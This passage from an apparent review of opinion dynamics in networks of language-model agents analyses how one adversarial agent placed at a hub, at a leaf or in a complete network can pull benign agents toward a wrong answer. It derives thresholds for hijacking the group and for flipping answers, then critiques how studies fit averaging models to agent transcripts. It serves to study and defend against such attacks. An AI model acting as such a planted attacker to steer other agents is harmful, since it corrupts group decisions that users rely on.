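When the attacker is a leaf, its opinion has to pass through the benign hub. Call the hub's movement h. The other leaves read only the hub and move by ψh, so

h = ψ [w_a + (1 − w_a) ψh], and so h = ψ w_a / [1 − ψ²(1 − w_a)].

| Attacker's position | How far benign agents move | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | ψ | 1/N + (N − 1)ψ/N |
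| Complete network | m | 1/N + (N − 1)m/N |
| Leaf of a star | h (hub), ψh (other leaves) | 1/N + [1 + (N − 2)ψ]h/N |

Abedini and colleagues give the formulas and chart the regions in which the attacker dominates. The figures below are new calculations from those formulas, using settings chosen for easy arithmetic rather than measured on any model. There are six agents, and w_a is 0.2, the weight an agent gives each of its five peers if it weights them equally. The first column of shares uses γ = 0.2 and α = 0.75, so ψ is 0.5. With the same inertia, a ψ of 0.9 requires anchoring of only about 0.03.

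| Attacker's position | Share at ψ = 0.5 | Share at ψ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Complete network | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.23 | 0.56 |

The order is the same for any group of three or more, as long as ψ and w_a are both between 0 and 1. A benign agent in a complete network reads other opinions that dilute the attacker's. When the attacker is a leaf, two agents' anchors weaken its influence on the other leaves, instead of one.

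If the five benign agents all start at 1 and the attacker is fixed at 0, then at ψ = 0.5 the benign agents end at 0.5 when the attacker is the hub of a star, and at 0.83 in a complete network. If the attacker is a leaf of the star, the hub ends at 0.875 and the other leaves at 0.94. With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.75, all the benign agents are within about 0.01 of these values after ten rounds, so anchoring could explain why real discussions settle so early, but so could fading trust in the attacker.

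Much of the attacker's influence reaches benign agents indirectly, through peers the attacker has already moved. In the complete network at ψ = 0.5, a benign agent moves by 0.17 in total, of which ψ w_a = 0.10 comes from reading the attacker directly and the rest comes from peers. At ψ = 0.9, the total is 0.64 and the direct part is 0.18, so over two thirds of the movement comes through other benign agents.

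### How capture returns

As ψ approaches 1, all three shares approach 1 and the attacker captures the network, as it does when nobody is anchored. The approach can be very uneven. For the complete network, the benign agents' movement can also be written as

m = w_a / [w_a + (1 − ψ)/ψ].

The term (1 − ψ)/ψ is the anchor's pull divided by the neighbours' pull. The attacker moves the benign agents more than halfway to its own view when its weight exceeds this ratio.

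Under pure averaging, an attacker with a weight of 0.01 still captures the group. At ψ = 0.999 it moves the others 91% of the way to its position, at 0.99 about half, and at 0.9 only 8%. A barely persuasive attacker can therefore move the group most of the way only if its peers have almost no attachment to their first opinions. The capture theorem is correct for groups with no anchoring, but it is a poor guide to groups with a little.

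### A share above one half

Abedini and colleagues treat the outcome as hijacked when the attacker's share is more than one half. For a hub, the condition 1 + (N − 1)ψ > N/2 rearranges to

ψ > (N − 2) / [2(N − 1)].

The same steps give a minimum weight for the other two positions. An attacker in a complete network needs

w_a > (N − 2)(1 − ψ) / (Nψ),

and an attacker at a leaf needs

w_a > (N − 2)(1 − ψ²) / [2ψ + (N − 2)ψ²].

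In a group of six with w_a at 0.2, the attacker's share passes one half at a ψ of 0.40 if the attacker is a hub, 0.77 in a complete network and 0.87 if it is a leaf. With inertia at 0.75, the benign agents can keep the share at one half or below with an anchoring γ of about 0.27 against a hub, 0.07 in a complete network and 0.035 against a leaf. A moderate attachment to first opinions is therefore more than enough in a complete network or against a leaf, but far too weak against a hub.

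In a group of six with ψ = 0.5, an attacker in the complete network would need a weight of two thirds from every peer to reach a share of one half. A leaf attacker would need a weight of 1.5 from the hub, which is impossible because weights can't exceed 1. Even if the hub listens only to the leaf attacker, the attacker's share can't exceed one half unless ψ is above about 0.59.

### The attacker's own opinion is part of the average

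The group's final average includes the attacker's own opinion, so moving that opinion by one unit changes the average even if no other agent reads the attacker. In that case the attacker's share is 1/N, or about 0.17 in a group of six.

The attacker's influence is clearer when the average covers only the other five agents. At ψ = 0.5, the shares of 0.58, 0.31 and 0.23 then fall to 0.50, 0.17 and 0.075. The attacker's own opinion made up more than half of the original share in the complete network, and an even larger part of it for the leaf attacker. At ψ = 0.9, the shares without the attacker are 0.90, 0.64 and 0.47. The leaf attacker's full share of 0.56 would count as a hijacked outcome, even though the average benign agent has moved slightly less than halfway toward the attacker's opinion.

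The relevant number depends on how the system produces its answer. If every agent votes and nobody knows which one is compromised, the average should include the attacker's own opinion. If one agent writes the answer for the group, as the hub of a star often does, the relevant quantity is that agent's opinion. When the hub writes the answer, an attacker at the hub decides it for any value of ψ. An attacker at a leaf has an influence equal to the hub's movement, which is 0.125 at ψ = 0.5 and lies between the leaf attacker's two shares.

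### Adding agents to the group

Abedini and colleagues conclude that more benign agents make all three layouts more robust, and the attacker's share falls in every case. But with a hub attacker, it falls only because the attacker is itself one of the N agents counted, and that 1/N shrinks as agents are added. At ψ = 0.5, the share is 0.58 with six agents and 0.52 with 21, but each leaf still moves by 0.5. A new leaf reads only the hub, so it can't help the existing leaves.

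The same happens in a complete network if the attacker keeps a fixed weight w_a as the group grows. The formula for m doesn't contain N, so the benign agents end where they did before. In a star network, a leaf attacker with a fixed weight at the hub still moves the hub and each other leaf by the same amounts. The benign average falls a little because the added agents are all leaves, which move less than the hub.

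Numbers do protect a group when the attacker's weight falls as the group grows. If each member of a complete network spreads its attention equally over its peers, w_a is 1/(N − 1), and the benign agents move by these amounts:

| Agents in total | ψ = 0.5 | ψ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

At ψ = 0.9, the attacker's full share stays above one half until the group has 12 agents. Abedini and colleagues prove that, with equal attention, the attacker's share goes to zero as the group grows without limit if the network is complete or the attacker is a leaf, and goes to ψ if the attacker is the hub. With a fixed weight, the share does not go to zero in any of these three cases.

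The benefit of a larger group therefore depends on the assumption that agents give every message equal weight. This is plausible if the messages look alike, but less so if the attacker writes the longest and most confident message or has a distinguishing role such as "domain expert". The attacker may then keep a fifth of everyone's attention even in a group of twenty.

### When answers flip

A share of one half is neither necessary nor sufficient for an attacker to cause a wrong answer, because the formulas track probabilities, while an agent's answer is the option with the highest probability.

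Suppose each benign agent starts with probability 0.7 on the right option and 0.075 on each of four wrong ones, while the attacker puts all its probability on one of the wrong options. If a benign agent moves a fraction m of the way toward the attacker, it ends with 0.7(1 − m) on the right option and 0.075(1 − m) + m on the attacker's. These are equal when m = 0.625/1.625, or about 0.38. Above that value the agent gives the wrong answer, although its starting opinion still contributes most of its final opinion until m reaches 0.5.

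If the right option starts ahead of the attacker's option by d, the answer flips at m = d/(1 + d). Abedini and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from their model.

| Probability on the right option | On each of the four others | Movement at which the answer flips | Attacker's full share then, with six agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.175 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
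| 0.7 | 0.075 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The last column assumes that all benign agents move equally, as they do with a hub attacker or in a complete network. An agent never has to move more than one half to flip, because even an agent that starts certain of the right answer flips at exactly one half.

An attacker with a small share can therefore flip a hesitant group. In the complete network at ψ = 0.5, the attacker's share of 0.31 is well short of a takeover, but all five benign agents would flip if they started with only 0.3 on the right option. A confident group can keep its answers even when the attacker's share is above one half. When benign agents start with 0.9 on the right option and ψ is 0.45, a hub attacker has a share of 0.54 and none of them flip.

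The group's average opinion and its majority vote can also disagree. If the agents start at 0.7 again and the attacker has a full share of 0.40, the average over all six agents is 0.42 for the right option and 0.445 for the attacker's. A system that picks the option with the highest average therefore gets the question wrong. But each benign agent has moved only 0.28 of the way towards the attacker's opinion and still gives the right answer, so a majority vote favours the right option five to one.

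Abedini and colleagues use the name "attack success rate" both for the attacker's share in their theory and for a count of flipped answers in their experiments. Their model doesn't imply that the two numbers should match. If the benign agents start with the same opinion on a question and shift by the same amount, either all of them flip or none do, regardless of the attacker's share. A rate between 0% and 100% can come from a mixture of questions, if the agents were much surer about some than others.

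## Reading opinions and influence weights from what language models write

The formulas for the attacker's share require a number for each agent's opinion in every round, and the weights the agent gives to its first opinion, its current opinion and its neighbours' opinions. Researchers therefore have to convert every message into a number and then determine the weights. Research teams do both differently, so their results are harder to compare than they look.

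### Four ways to turn a message into a number

The simplest method is to ask the agent for its probabilities, as Abedini and colleagues do, so that no second model has to interpret the answer. But the agent chooses a letter from A to E before it writes the probabilities, so it may just pick numbers that fit the letter. Every prompt after the solo answer also includes the agent's previous probabilities, and an agent that simply copies them will appear to have high inertia.

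This readout also doesn't fully match the equation, which averages the neighbours' opinions, because the prompt template lists only their answers and reasoning, not their probabilities. Neighbours at 0.55 and 0.95 can both appear as "B", so the listener has to infer the difference from their reasoning.

In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have agents discuss the question "What kind of person is Noah?" in messages of under 100 words, without giving numerical ratings. A separate model, trained on 124 million tweets, scores how positive each message sounds. This method uses the same scorer for every language model and doesn't require agents to estimate their own confidence. However, a message's sentiment can differ from its stance. For example, "The rumours about Noah are vicious lies" sounds angry but defends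 him. The error is probably small when the question is whether someone is nice, but could be serious on a political topic.

In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) measure opinions on climate change, vaccines and gun control by comparing each post with two reference texts, one for a claim and one against it. A model turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The opinion is the post's similarity to the text in favour minus its similarity to the text against. Ordinary embeddings mostly reflect a text's topic, which puts "I love it" close to "I hate it", so Probine and colleagues use a model designed to separate opposed stances. The method works on any post without interrupting the discussion. However, the zero point depends on the wording of the two references, and a balanced post can get the same score as an off-topic one.

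Agents also post at random times, which adds an error unrelated to language. Probine and colleagues divide time into steps and carry an agent's last opinion forward if it posts nothing during a step. If an agent posts once per step on average, about 37% of steps contain no post, and its opinion appears unchanged in all of them. This raises the estimated weight the agent places on its own current opinion, so Probine and colleagues treat the size of that weight as an artefact of the time scale.

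Researchers can compute a model's credence in a claim from token probabilities instead of its written answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A researcher can ask "Is the claim true? Answer yes or no" and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The result shows small changes of opinion before the written answer flips. But not every provider gives access to these probabilities, and they partly reflect wording biases, such as a bias toward "yes" or the letter A. If the model reasons before answering, the reasoning has often already determined the answer, which pushes the credence close to 0 or 1.

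These differences matter because the four scales differ by more than a shift or a stretch. Influence weights sum to 1, so adding 0.2 to every opinion or halving all of them leaves the weights unchanged, but a nonlinear change of scale alters them. Suppose a listener at 0.5 hears a speaker at 0.99 and moves to 0.91. The listener has moved 84% of the way on the probability scale, but only about half of the way on the log-odds scale, which spreads out values near 0 and 1. A weight estimated with one readout therefore can't simply be reused with another.

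### Weights written into the prompt

The influence weights can come from an instruction in the prompt, from a program that does the averaging itself, or from a fit to a finished discussion. A paper can report that language models follow the equation in any of these cases, but what that claim means depends on where the weights came from.

Yazici and colleagues put the influence weights in the system prompt. If the opinions then move as the equation predicts, this shows that the model can follow an averaging rule, but not that it would do so without being given the weights.

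The opinion formation that Abedini and colleagues observe is only partly "organic", the word they use in contrasting their work with studies that design the simulation to match the equation. Their system prompts include text that sets the agent's agreeableness at one of three levels. At the high level, the prompt tells the agent to shift its belief by 70–80% when a peer offers any reasoning, and by 85–95% when several peers agree. At the low level, it tells the agent to repeat its previous probabilities unless a peer proves its answer impossible. An agent that obeyed either instruction would come close to averaging opinions with a known weight.

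The medium level, by contrast, calls for a shift of 30–40% when a peer exposes a real flaw and at most 5–10% otherwise, so the quality of the argument should matter and a single fixed weight shouldn't be enough. A good fit there would be more informative about how language models behave than a good fit at the high level. Abedini and colleagues report their fit averaged over the trait settings, so we can't compare the two levels.

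### Agents built to follow the equation

He and colleagues design each agent's prompt to mirror the equation. In their DeGroot version, the prompt contains the agent's own previous message and the other agents' current ones. The Friedkin–Johnsen version adds the agent's first message. Both versions instruct the agent to combine the others' messages with its previous opinions. Five copies of one model start from five different stances and talk for 20 rounds. He and colleagues then estimate the weights by least squares, choosing the weights that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors.

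In the DeGroot version, that sum is 0.0087 for DeepSeek V3 and 1.10 for Mistral Large. It covers 95 predictions (19 steps for each of five agents), so the typical error is about 0.01 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.11 for Mistral Large on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 are in between.

All five language models fit worse in the Friedkin–Johnsen version than in the DeGroot version. The two versions are separate discussions with different prompts, so comparing their residuals can't show which equation describes language models better. On the same data, the Friedkin–Johnsen model would fit at least as well, because the DeGroot model is a special case of it. The estimated anchoring is also low, from about 2% on average for Mistral Large to 18% for GPT-4o mini, even though each agent's first message stayed in its prompt.

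A small residual is easy to get in this design, because a group that agrees early and then stops moving leaves small errors under almost any averaging rule. The Friedkin–Johnsen fit also has 25 free parameters (20 weights and five levels of anchoring) to explain 95 opinions, and He and colleagues don't hold back any rounds to test it on.

In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, a program does the averaging and the language model only writes and reads comments. One call turns an agent's stored number into a comment of one or two sentences, and a second call reads the comment and returns a number between 0 and 1. Errors can arise when the number is converted to words and back.

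The experiments use 20 agents who all hear each other argue about whether an invented town should expand its railway or keep its roads. In one condition, groups of stubborn agents hold the extreme opinions, and easily moved agents hold opinions in between. In the earlier formula, the stubborn agents have a peer pull ψ of 0.17 and the others have 0.77. The agents' final opinions matched the Friedkin–Johnsen prediction with an R² of 0.93 to 0.99 across four models.

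R² compares a prediction's squared error with the squared error of always guessing the average. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 if they do no better than the average, and negative if they do worse. Here the researchers chose the weights beforehand and refitted nothing. The test can fail, because when they switched off the gradual forgetting that creates the anchor, the R² for the same kind of prediction fell to −1.1 in the one model they checked.

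They also tried to estimate each agent's stubbornness from how far it moved after hearing a comment, given the number the speaker really held. Across seven settings from 0.5 to 32, the estimates were in the right order on all four models. However, agents set to 32 were estimated at 25 to 30, and agents set to 1 at 0.3 to 0.5. A fit to text may therefore rank agents correctly but make all of them look easier to move than they are.

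### How small misreadings add up

In these discussions, the two GPT models made moderate opinions sound more extreme in both directions. Llama shifted all opinions toward the roads. Claude exaggerated only the opinions that favored the roads, so an opinion of 0.35 came across to listeners as 0.24. The town is invented, so these shifts are unlikely to reflect views about transport.

| Model | Correlation between the speaker's number and the listeners' reading | Where an easily moved group settled (prediction 0.50) | R² with stubborn camps |
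|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

Two of the four groups ended up far from the prediction, despite the reassuring correlations. A small push in one direction barely changes a correlation, even when the push accumulates. The agents in these groups have a peer pull of about 0.97, so by the earlier formula their opinions settle at a distance from where they started of about 33 times the size of a single misreading, if the scale has room. If every agent had the stubborn camps' setting, the multiple would be about 0.2.

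The researchers corrected each reader model for overconfidence, using 100 comments that one person had scored by hand. A typical correction changes a stated 0.9 to about 0.75. But the correction treats both sides of the neutral point alike, so it can't fix a reader's lean toward one side.

Once a round, every agent also reported its own opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. These reports correlated with the stored numbers at 0.98 to 0.99, which supports asking agents directly. The test is limited because the prompt gave the language model its opinion as a phrase, such as "genuinely torn and balanced", and the model only had to turn the phrase back into a number. An ordinary discussion has no stored number for comparison, so a drift caused by the wording of messages looks the same as a drift in the agents' opinions.

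### How well the equation fits the discussions of Abedini and colleagues

Abedini and colleagues tested six models in groups of four, six or eight agents. Each group included one attacker and ran for ten rounds. The questions were 100 from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and 100 from ToolBench, which the researchers turned into a choice among five named software tools.

They fitted the equation in two main ways. For the descriptive fit, they chose the parameters that minimise the mean squared error over the whole discussion. For the predictive test, they fitted the equation to rounds 0 to 7 only, ran it forward through rounds 8 to 10, and compared the result with what the agents wrote in those rounds. The R² values below are averaged over networks and trait settings.

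| Model | CommonsenseQA, all rounds | CommonsenseQA, rounds 8–10 predicted | ToolBench, all rounds | ToolBench, rounds 8–10 predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.981 | 0.966 | 0.982 | 0.962 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.973 | 0.965 | 0.978 | 0.968 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.972 | 0.945 | 0.976 | 0.945 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.956 | 0.927 | 0.947 | 0.903 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.927 | 0.857 | 0.944 | 0.899 |
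| Ministral-3-14B | 0.853 | 0.772 | 0.851 | 0.766 |

The range is 0.851 to 0.982 for the descriptive fit and 0.766 to 0.968 for the prediction. Expressed as a probability, the typical error in rounds 8 to 10 ranges from about 0.05 for Qwen3 to about 0.18 for Ministral, the smallest of the six models.

Abedini and colleagues also tried updating the parameters after each new round, which slightly improved the prediction for every model on both question sets. They took this as a sign that the later rounds aren't perfectly stationary, which would mean that the weights drift a little as the discussion goes on.

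### What such an R² shows

Agents that jumped between options at random, or reversed themselves after every new argument, wouldn't produce these numbers. Ministral's lower scores also show that the measure can distinguish a noisy model from a steady one.

The R² is also hard to interpret because the March 2026 preprint doesn't report how many parameters were fitted per discussion or whether the attacker's opinions count toward the R². It doesn't compare the equation with a rival model, or with a baseline that predicts no change after round 7.

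The number of parameters is probably not the main worry. Taken literally, the equation for a complete network of six agents has nine free parameters: anchoring and inertia for two kinds of agent, plus six weights that sum to 1. Ten rounds of probabilities from six agents give 240 numbers to fit them to. If each agent's innate opinion were also fitted, there would be 33 parameters, but Abedini and colleagues describe the parameter space as low-dimensional, which suggests that the innate opinions weren't fitted.

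Including the attacker could raise R² a lot more. Suppose five benign agents give the attacker's option an average probability of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the equation explains half of that variation, for an R² of 0.5. With a sixth agent, an attacker who stays at 1 throughout and whom any model can predict without error, the R² for all six is about 0.96. The equation explains the benign agents no better than before, and the increase comes entirely from the gap between them and the attacker.

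Differences between options could inflate R² in the same way. An agent that gives one option 0.8 and the other four 0.05 each, and never changes its mind, produces a variance of 0.09 across its five probabilities. Dividing the reported errors by 1 − R² gives a rough estimate of the variance that Abedini and colleagues had to explain, between 0.07 and 0.13. Pooling five options would produce about that much variance even if no agent changed its opinion. This doesn't prove that they pooled the options, since large changes on a single option could give a similar figure. But if they did, a good part of the R² may only reflect which option each agent prefers.

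By rounds 8 to 10, little change is left to predict. In the earlier example with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.75, where the agent's opinion falls from 1 toward 0.5, it is 0.514 at round 7 and 0.503 at round 10, so guessing that it stays at its round-7 value is never off by more than 0.011. In an example discussion from Abedini and colleagues, all the benign agents have adopted the attacker's answer by round 2 and keep it until the end. The equation's R² on the last three rounds could count as evidence for averaging only if the equation predicts those rounds better than the guess that opinions stay where they were at round 7. It may well do so, but the preprint doesn't report the comparison.

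A better test would fit the model to rounds 0 and 1 and predict the later rounds, leave the attacker out, and score only the change from each agent's first opinion. It would also compare competing models, as Probine and colleagues do by fitting eight to the same data. In several of their settings, a model in which agents ignore each other predicted as well as any of the others.

### Why a good fit need not identify the weights

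A parameter is identifiable if the data could have come from only one value of it. Final opinions alone are not enough to distinguish anchoring from inertia, as the formula for ψ showed. Recording opinions in every round helps, but other ambiguities remain even when the model fits the data perfectly.

If two neighbours always hold the same opinion, any split of a listener's weight between them gives the same predictions. Copies of the same model that give similar answers and then agree come close to this case, so a discussion that settles quickly contains little information about which agents influenced which.

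Probine and colleagues had this problem with their measure of how strongly agents favour like-minded neighbours. Varying the measure across its full range changed the fitting error by at most about 1%, and in one case the best value was the highest they tried. They also compared fitting a separate weight for every link with fitting a few coefficients shared by the whole network. The separate weights lowered the error on the training runs by about 3%. On new runs, they lowered the error in the average opinion from 0.207 to 0.192 in one case but raised it from 0.249 to 0.310 in the other.

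The same caution applies to the weights that He and colleagues estimate for a mixed group. In the DeGroot version, DeepSeek V3 gives 76% of its weight to Qwen2.5 and none to itself. In the Friedkin–Johnsen version, it gives Qwen2.5 nothing, Mistral Large 66% and itself the rest. These are again two separate discussions, so the agents may really have behaved differently. He and colleagues interpret such weights as patterns of trust between models, but one conversation per version is weak evidence for that.

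The most serious ambiguity is that different weights on the attacker can produce the same opinions. Suppose an agent starts at 0.9 and reads only an attacker at 0. If it gives a weight of 0.2 to its initial opinion, 0.6 to its current opinion and 0.2 to the attacker, its next opinion is 0.18 plus 0.6 times its current one. A second agent also starts at 0.9 but gives no weight to its initial opinion. It gives 0.3 to a built-in leaning at 0.6, 0.6 to its current opinion and 0.1 to the attacker, so its next opinion is also 0.18 plus 0.6 times its current one. The two agents produce the same number in every round and settle at 0.45, so any measure of fit, including R², will rate the two explanations equally.

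If the attacker's opinion moves from 0 to 1, the first agent settles at 0.95 and the second at 0.70, so the attacker has twice as much influence over the first. Within one discussion, an agent's initial opinion and its built-in leaning are both constant, so the data determine only their combined effect. Abedini and colleagues don't separate them either, since they define an agent's innate belief as its pre-trained bias, its system prompt or a mixture of the two. Separating the initial opinion from the built-in leaning requires repeated discussions of the same topic in which the agents start from different opinions.

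## Whether language models average: initial opinions against built-in leanings

Yazici and colleagues ran discussions of this kind with groups of 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents. Some groups started with a large majority in favour of bitcoin and others with a large majority against it. The groups that started against bitcoin tended to stay there, but those that started in favour could still turn against it. On veganism, opinion drifted toward approval instead. If the agents had simply averaged their opinions, each group would have ended near its starting majority.

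This pattern suggests a built-in leaning, an opinion on a topic that a model drifts toward regardless of the opinion its prompt assigns or what its peers write. A strong leaning would undermine the main use of the averaging rule, which is to predict a group's final opinions from its initial ones.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, breaks the averaging rule into three assumptions: an agent's new opinion stays within the range of the opinions it reads, discussion leaves the group's average unchanged (if all agents have equal influence), and the weights depend on who reads whom but not on what a message contains.

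### The right speed and the wrong destination

In their main experiments, Yazici and colleagues ran 315 discussions of 80 rounds on topics such as euthanasia, remote work and Cristiano Ronaldo. They prompted each agent to be for, neutral or against at random. Most groups came close to agreement, and the final standard deviation of their opinions averaged 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 110 discussions with varied networks and self-weights, the time disagreement took to halve closely matched the formula based on the second eigenvalue.

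However, the opinions the groups agreed on typically differed from the DeGroot prediction by 0.32. When Yazici and colleagues sorted opinions into for, neutral and against, the prediction was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. With only two categories, for and against, it was right 60% of the time.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence against the averaging rule than they appear. When 20 agents start with random opinions, their average opinion is almost always near neutral. If all agents have equal influence, the standard deviation of this average across discussions is only about 0.09. The starting averages therefore hardly differed, and the errors mainly show that groups ended far from neutral. The discussions of bitcoin and veganism that began with lopsided opinions are a better test, and the averaging rule fails there too.

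A group can reach agreement about as fast as plain averaging predicts but settle on a different opinion, because a shared leaning shifts every agent the same way. Suppose each agent averages as usual but gives weight k to a shared leaning b. The leaning cancels out of the difference between any two agents' opinions, so each round multiplies the disagreement by (1 − k)λ₂ instead of λ₂. With k at 0.02 and λ₂ at 0.5, the halving time falls only from 1 round to 0.97. But the starting average loses 2% of its remaining influence every round, so after 80 rounds it has about a fifth of its original influence.

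Agreement depended partly on the numerical weights in the prompts. In 108 discussions without them, the final disagreement was twice as large, at 0.165.

### How much a leaning explains

To measure how strong leanings are, Probine and colleagues added one to the equation:

x_i(t+1) = c x_i(t) + q P_i(t) + γ x_i(0) + k b.

The four weights sum to 1, P_i(t) is again the average opinion of the agents that i reads, and the leaning b is the same for every agent. Setting k to 0 gives the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

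For each of three small models and three topics, they ran groups of 30 agents on random networks. They fitted the weights to 24 discussions and tested the predictions on eight others. The last column below shows how much adding a built-in leaning to the Friedkin–Johnsen model reduces its error in predicting the group's average opinion. The weights come from a version that also lets agents favour opinions close to their own.

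| Model and topic | Neighbours (q) | Initial opinion (γ) | Leaning (k) | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, climate | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 14% |
| Gemma 3, gun control | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 25% |
| Gemma 3, vaccines | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 85% |
| Llama 3.1, climate | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 81% |
| Llama 3.1, gun control | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Llama 3.1, vaccines | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 88% |
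| Qwen3, climate | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 56% |
| Qwen3, gun control | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 66% |
| Qwen3, vaccines | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 60% |

Anchoring was close to zero everywhere, and adding it to the DeGroot model barely changed the predictions. According to the fitted weights, if every agent in a group started one unit higher, the group would end at most 0.12 units higher. The weak anchoring is surprising because the prompt restated the assigned stance before every post and called it the agent's "stable perspective".

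Homophily, a preference for similar opinions, also added little. It lowered the error in the group's average by up to 15% when the equation had no leaning, but changed it by no more than about 2% in either direction when a leaning was included.

The weights seem to carry over between networks, although the evidence is indirect. Each discussion used a new random network, so the eight test discussions used networks that weren't in the fit. In a further test, with 60 Llama agents discussing vaccines, including the leaning again reduced the error by 88%. But Probine and colleagues didn't fit the weights on one type of network and test them on another, and agents that give their neighbours so little weight would hardly respond to a change of network anyway.

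Including the leaning term improved predictions of the group's average opinion but raised the error in the predicted variance by 6% to 21%. Some of the apparent leaning may come from the measurement. All nine fitted leanings were on the "in favour" side of the scale, which could reflect the models or a misplaced zero point. When Probine and colleagues rated 100 climate posts by hand, they found the automatic scores noisier for sceptical posts. They warn that the leaning term may combine several such effects with the model's own views.

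### Opinions that leave the starting range

An average can't exceed its highest input, but in some discussions the agents' probabilities rise above all their starting values. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, gave groups of three agents a list of symptoms and asked for the five most likely diseases, with probabilities. Each agent then read one other agent's answer in each of five rounds. In one Llama-3.1-70B discussion, the agents initially gave COVID, the correct answer, a probability of about 0.60, which rose to 0.93. The Friedkin–Johnsen model can't produce this rise either.

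Across 90 discussions of ten cases, the probability of the right disease moved at least 0.02 outside the range of the three starting opinions in about 75% of runs for all three models tested. That rate alone is weak evidence against averaging, because each run also has 15 later opinions, and if all 18 were random draws, the highest would come after the start in 83% of runs. Moves of more than 0.10 outside the range are better evidence, and they occurred in 77% of runs for Llama, 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b.

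Pokharel and Dantu explain the escapes by giving each agent a "hidden anchor", their term for a built-in leaning. In every round, the agent's opinion moves by a fraction α of the distance to its neighbour's opinion and a fraction β of the distance to its own leaning. They estimate both fractions, and then the leaning, by least squares. The estimated β was about 0.35 for all three models, but Llama's leaning typically lay 0.33 outside the starting range, compared with about 0.10 for the other two models.

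They then fitted each equation to two runs of a case and predicted the changes between rounds in a third run. The table gives the R² of those predictions.

| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | With a leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

Pokharel and Dantu state that their positive result depends on one model, Llama. Even for Llama, the confidence interval for β included zero in 46% of the individual estimates.

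Agents can also leave the range of their initial opinions without any built-in leaning if they treat each other's answers as evidence. Suppose two diseases are equally likely beforehand and two doctors independently give the same one a probability of 0.6. Combining their evidence by Bayes' rule gives 0.69. But copies of one model reading the same symptoms are hardly independent, and an agent that counts a peer's answer again in every round will become far too confident. Llama, which left the range most, favoured the right disease at the end of only 43% of its runs, compared with 57% for each of the other models.

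### What happens in a single exchange

Dhayalkar measured individual updates in eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a claim and a number, such as 35%, presented as the model's own earlier confidence in the claim. A message then reported another participant's number, and Dhayalkar read the model's new confidence from its token probabilities. The claims were 15 facts, 15 common myths and 15 open questions. Dhayalkar combined them with seven starting numbers, seven peer numbers and four wordings, and added controls without a peer, for a total of 73,080 measurements.

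| Model | Outside the range | Outside, against its own drift | Away from the peer | Shift on true claims | Shift on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68.3% | 38.0% | 21.9% | +0.229 | +0.248 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.9% | 10.2% | 18.6% | +0.100 | +0.096 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.3% | 8.5% | 8.1% | +0.003 | −0.070 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.1% | 12.7% | 21.5% | +0.069 | −0.025 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.2% | +0.102 | −0.015 |
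| Gemma-2-9B | 38.0% | 4.9% | 24.2% | +0.107 | −0.040 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.4% | 3.7% | 14.3% | +0.187 | −0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.2% | 8.5% | 4.7% | +0.050 | −0.084 |

The last two columns show how far the average of two agents' opinions moves when each reads the other. Averaging with equal weights predicts zero in every column.

In a seventh of the exchanges, the peer's number equalled the model's own, so the range was a single point and almost any movement counted as an escape. The column headed "against its own drift" is more informative because it leaves out escapes in the direction the model moves when asked to reconsider without a peer. For most of the models, this removes at least two thirds of the escapes, which suggests that these models were mostly returning to a built-in leaning when they left the range.

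Dhayalkar interprets movement away from a peer as active repulsion. Averaging the agent's and peer's opinions with positive weights cannot produce this movement, but adding a built-in leaning to the average can. Suppose an agent at 0.5 reads a peer at 0.2 and has a leaning of 0.9. If it gives a weight of 0.7 to its own opinion, 0.1 to the peer's and 0.2 to the leaning, it moves to 0.55, away from the peer. The smaller number of cases in which an agent moves away from a peer and against its model's own drift are harder to explain this way.

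The two smallest Qwen models moved up about as much on false claims as on true ones, so they were agreeing with whatever was under discussion. The other six moved up on true claims and down on false ones. A leaning can therefore reflect real knowledge, in which case returning to it corrects a wrong opinion set by the prompt.

### Twelve real agents and ten thousand simulated ones

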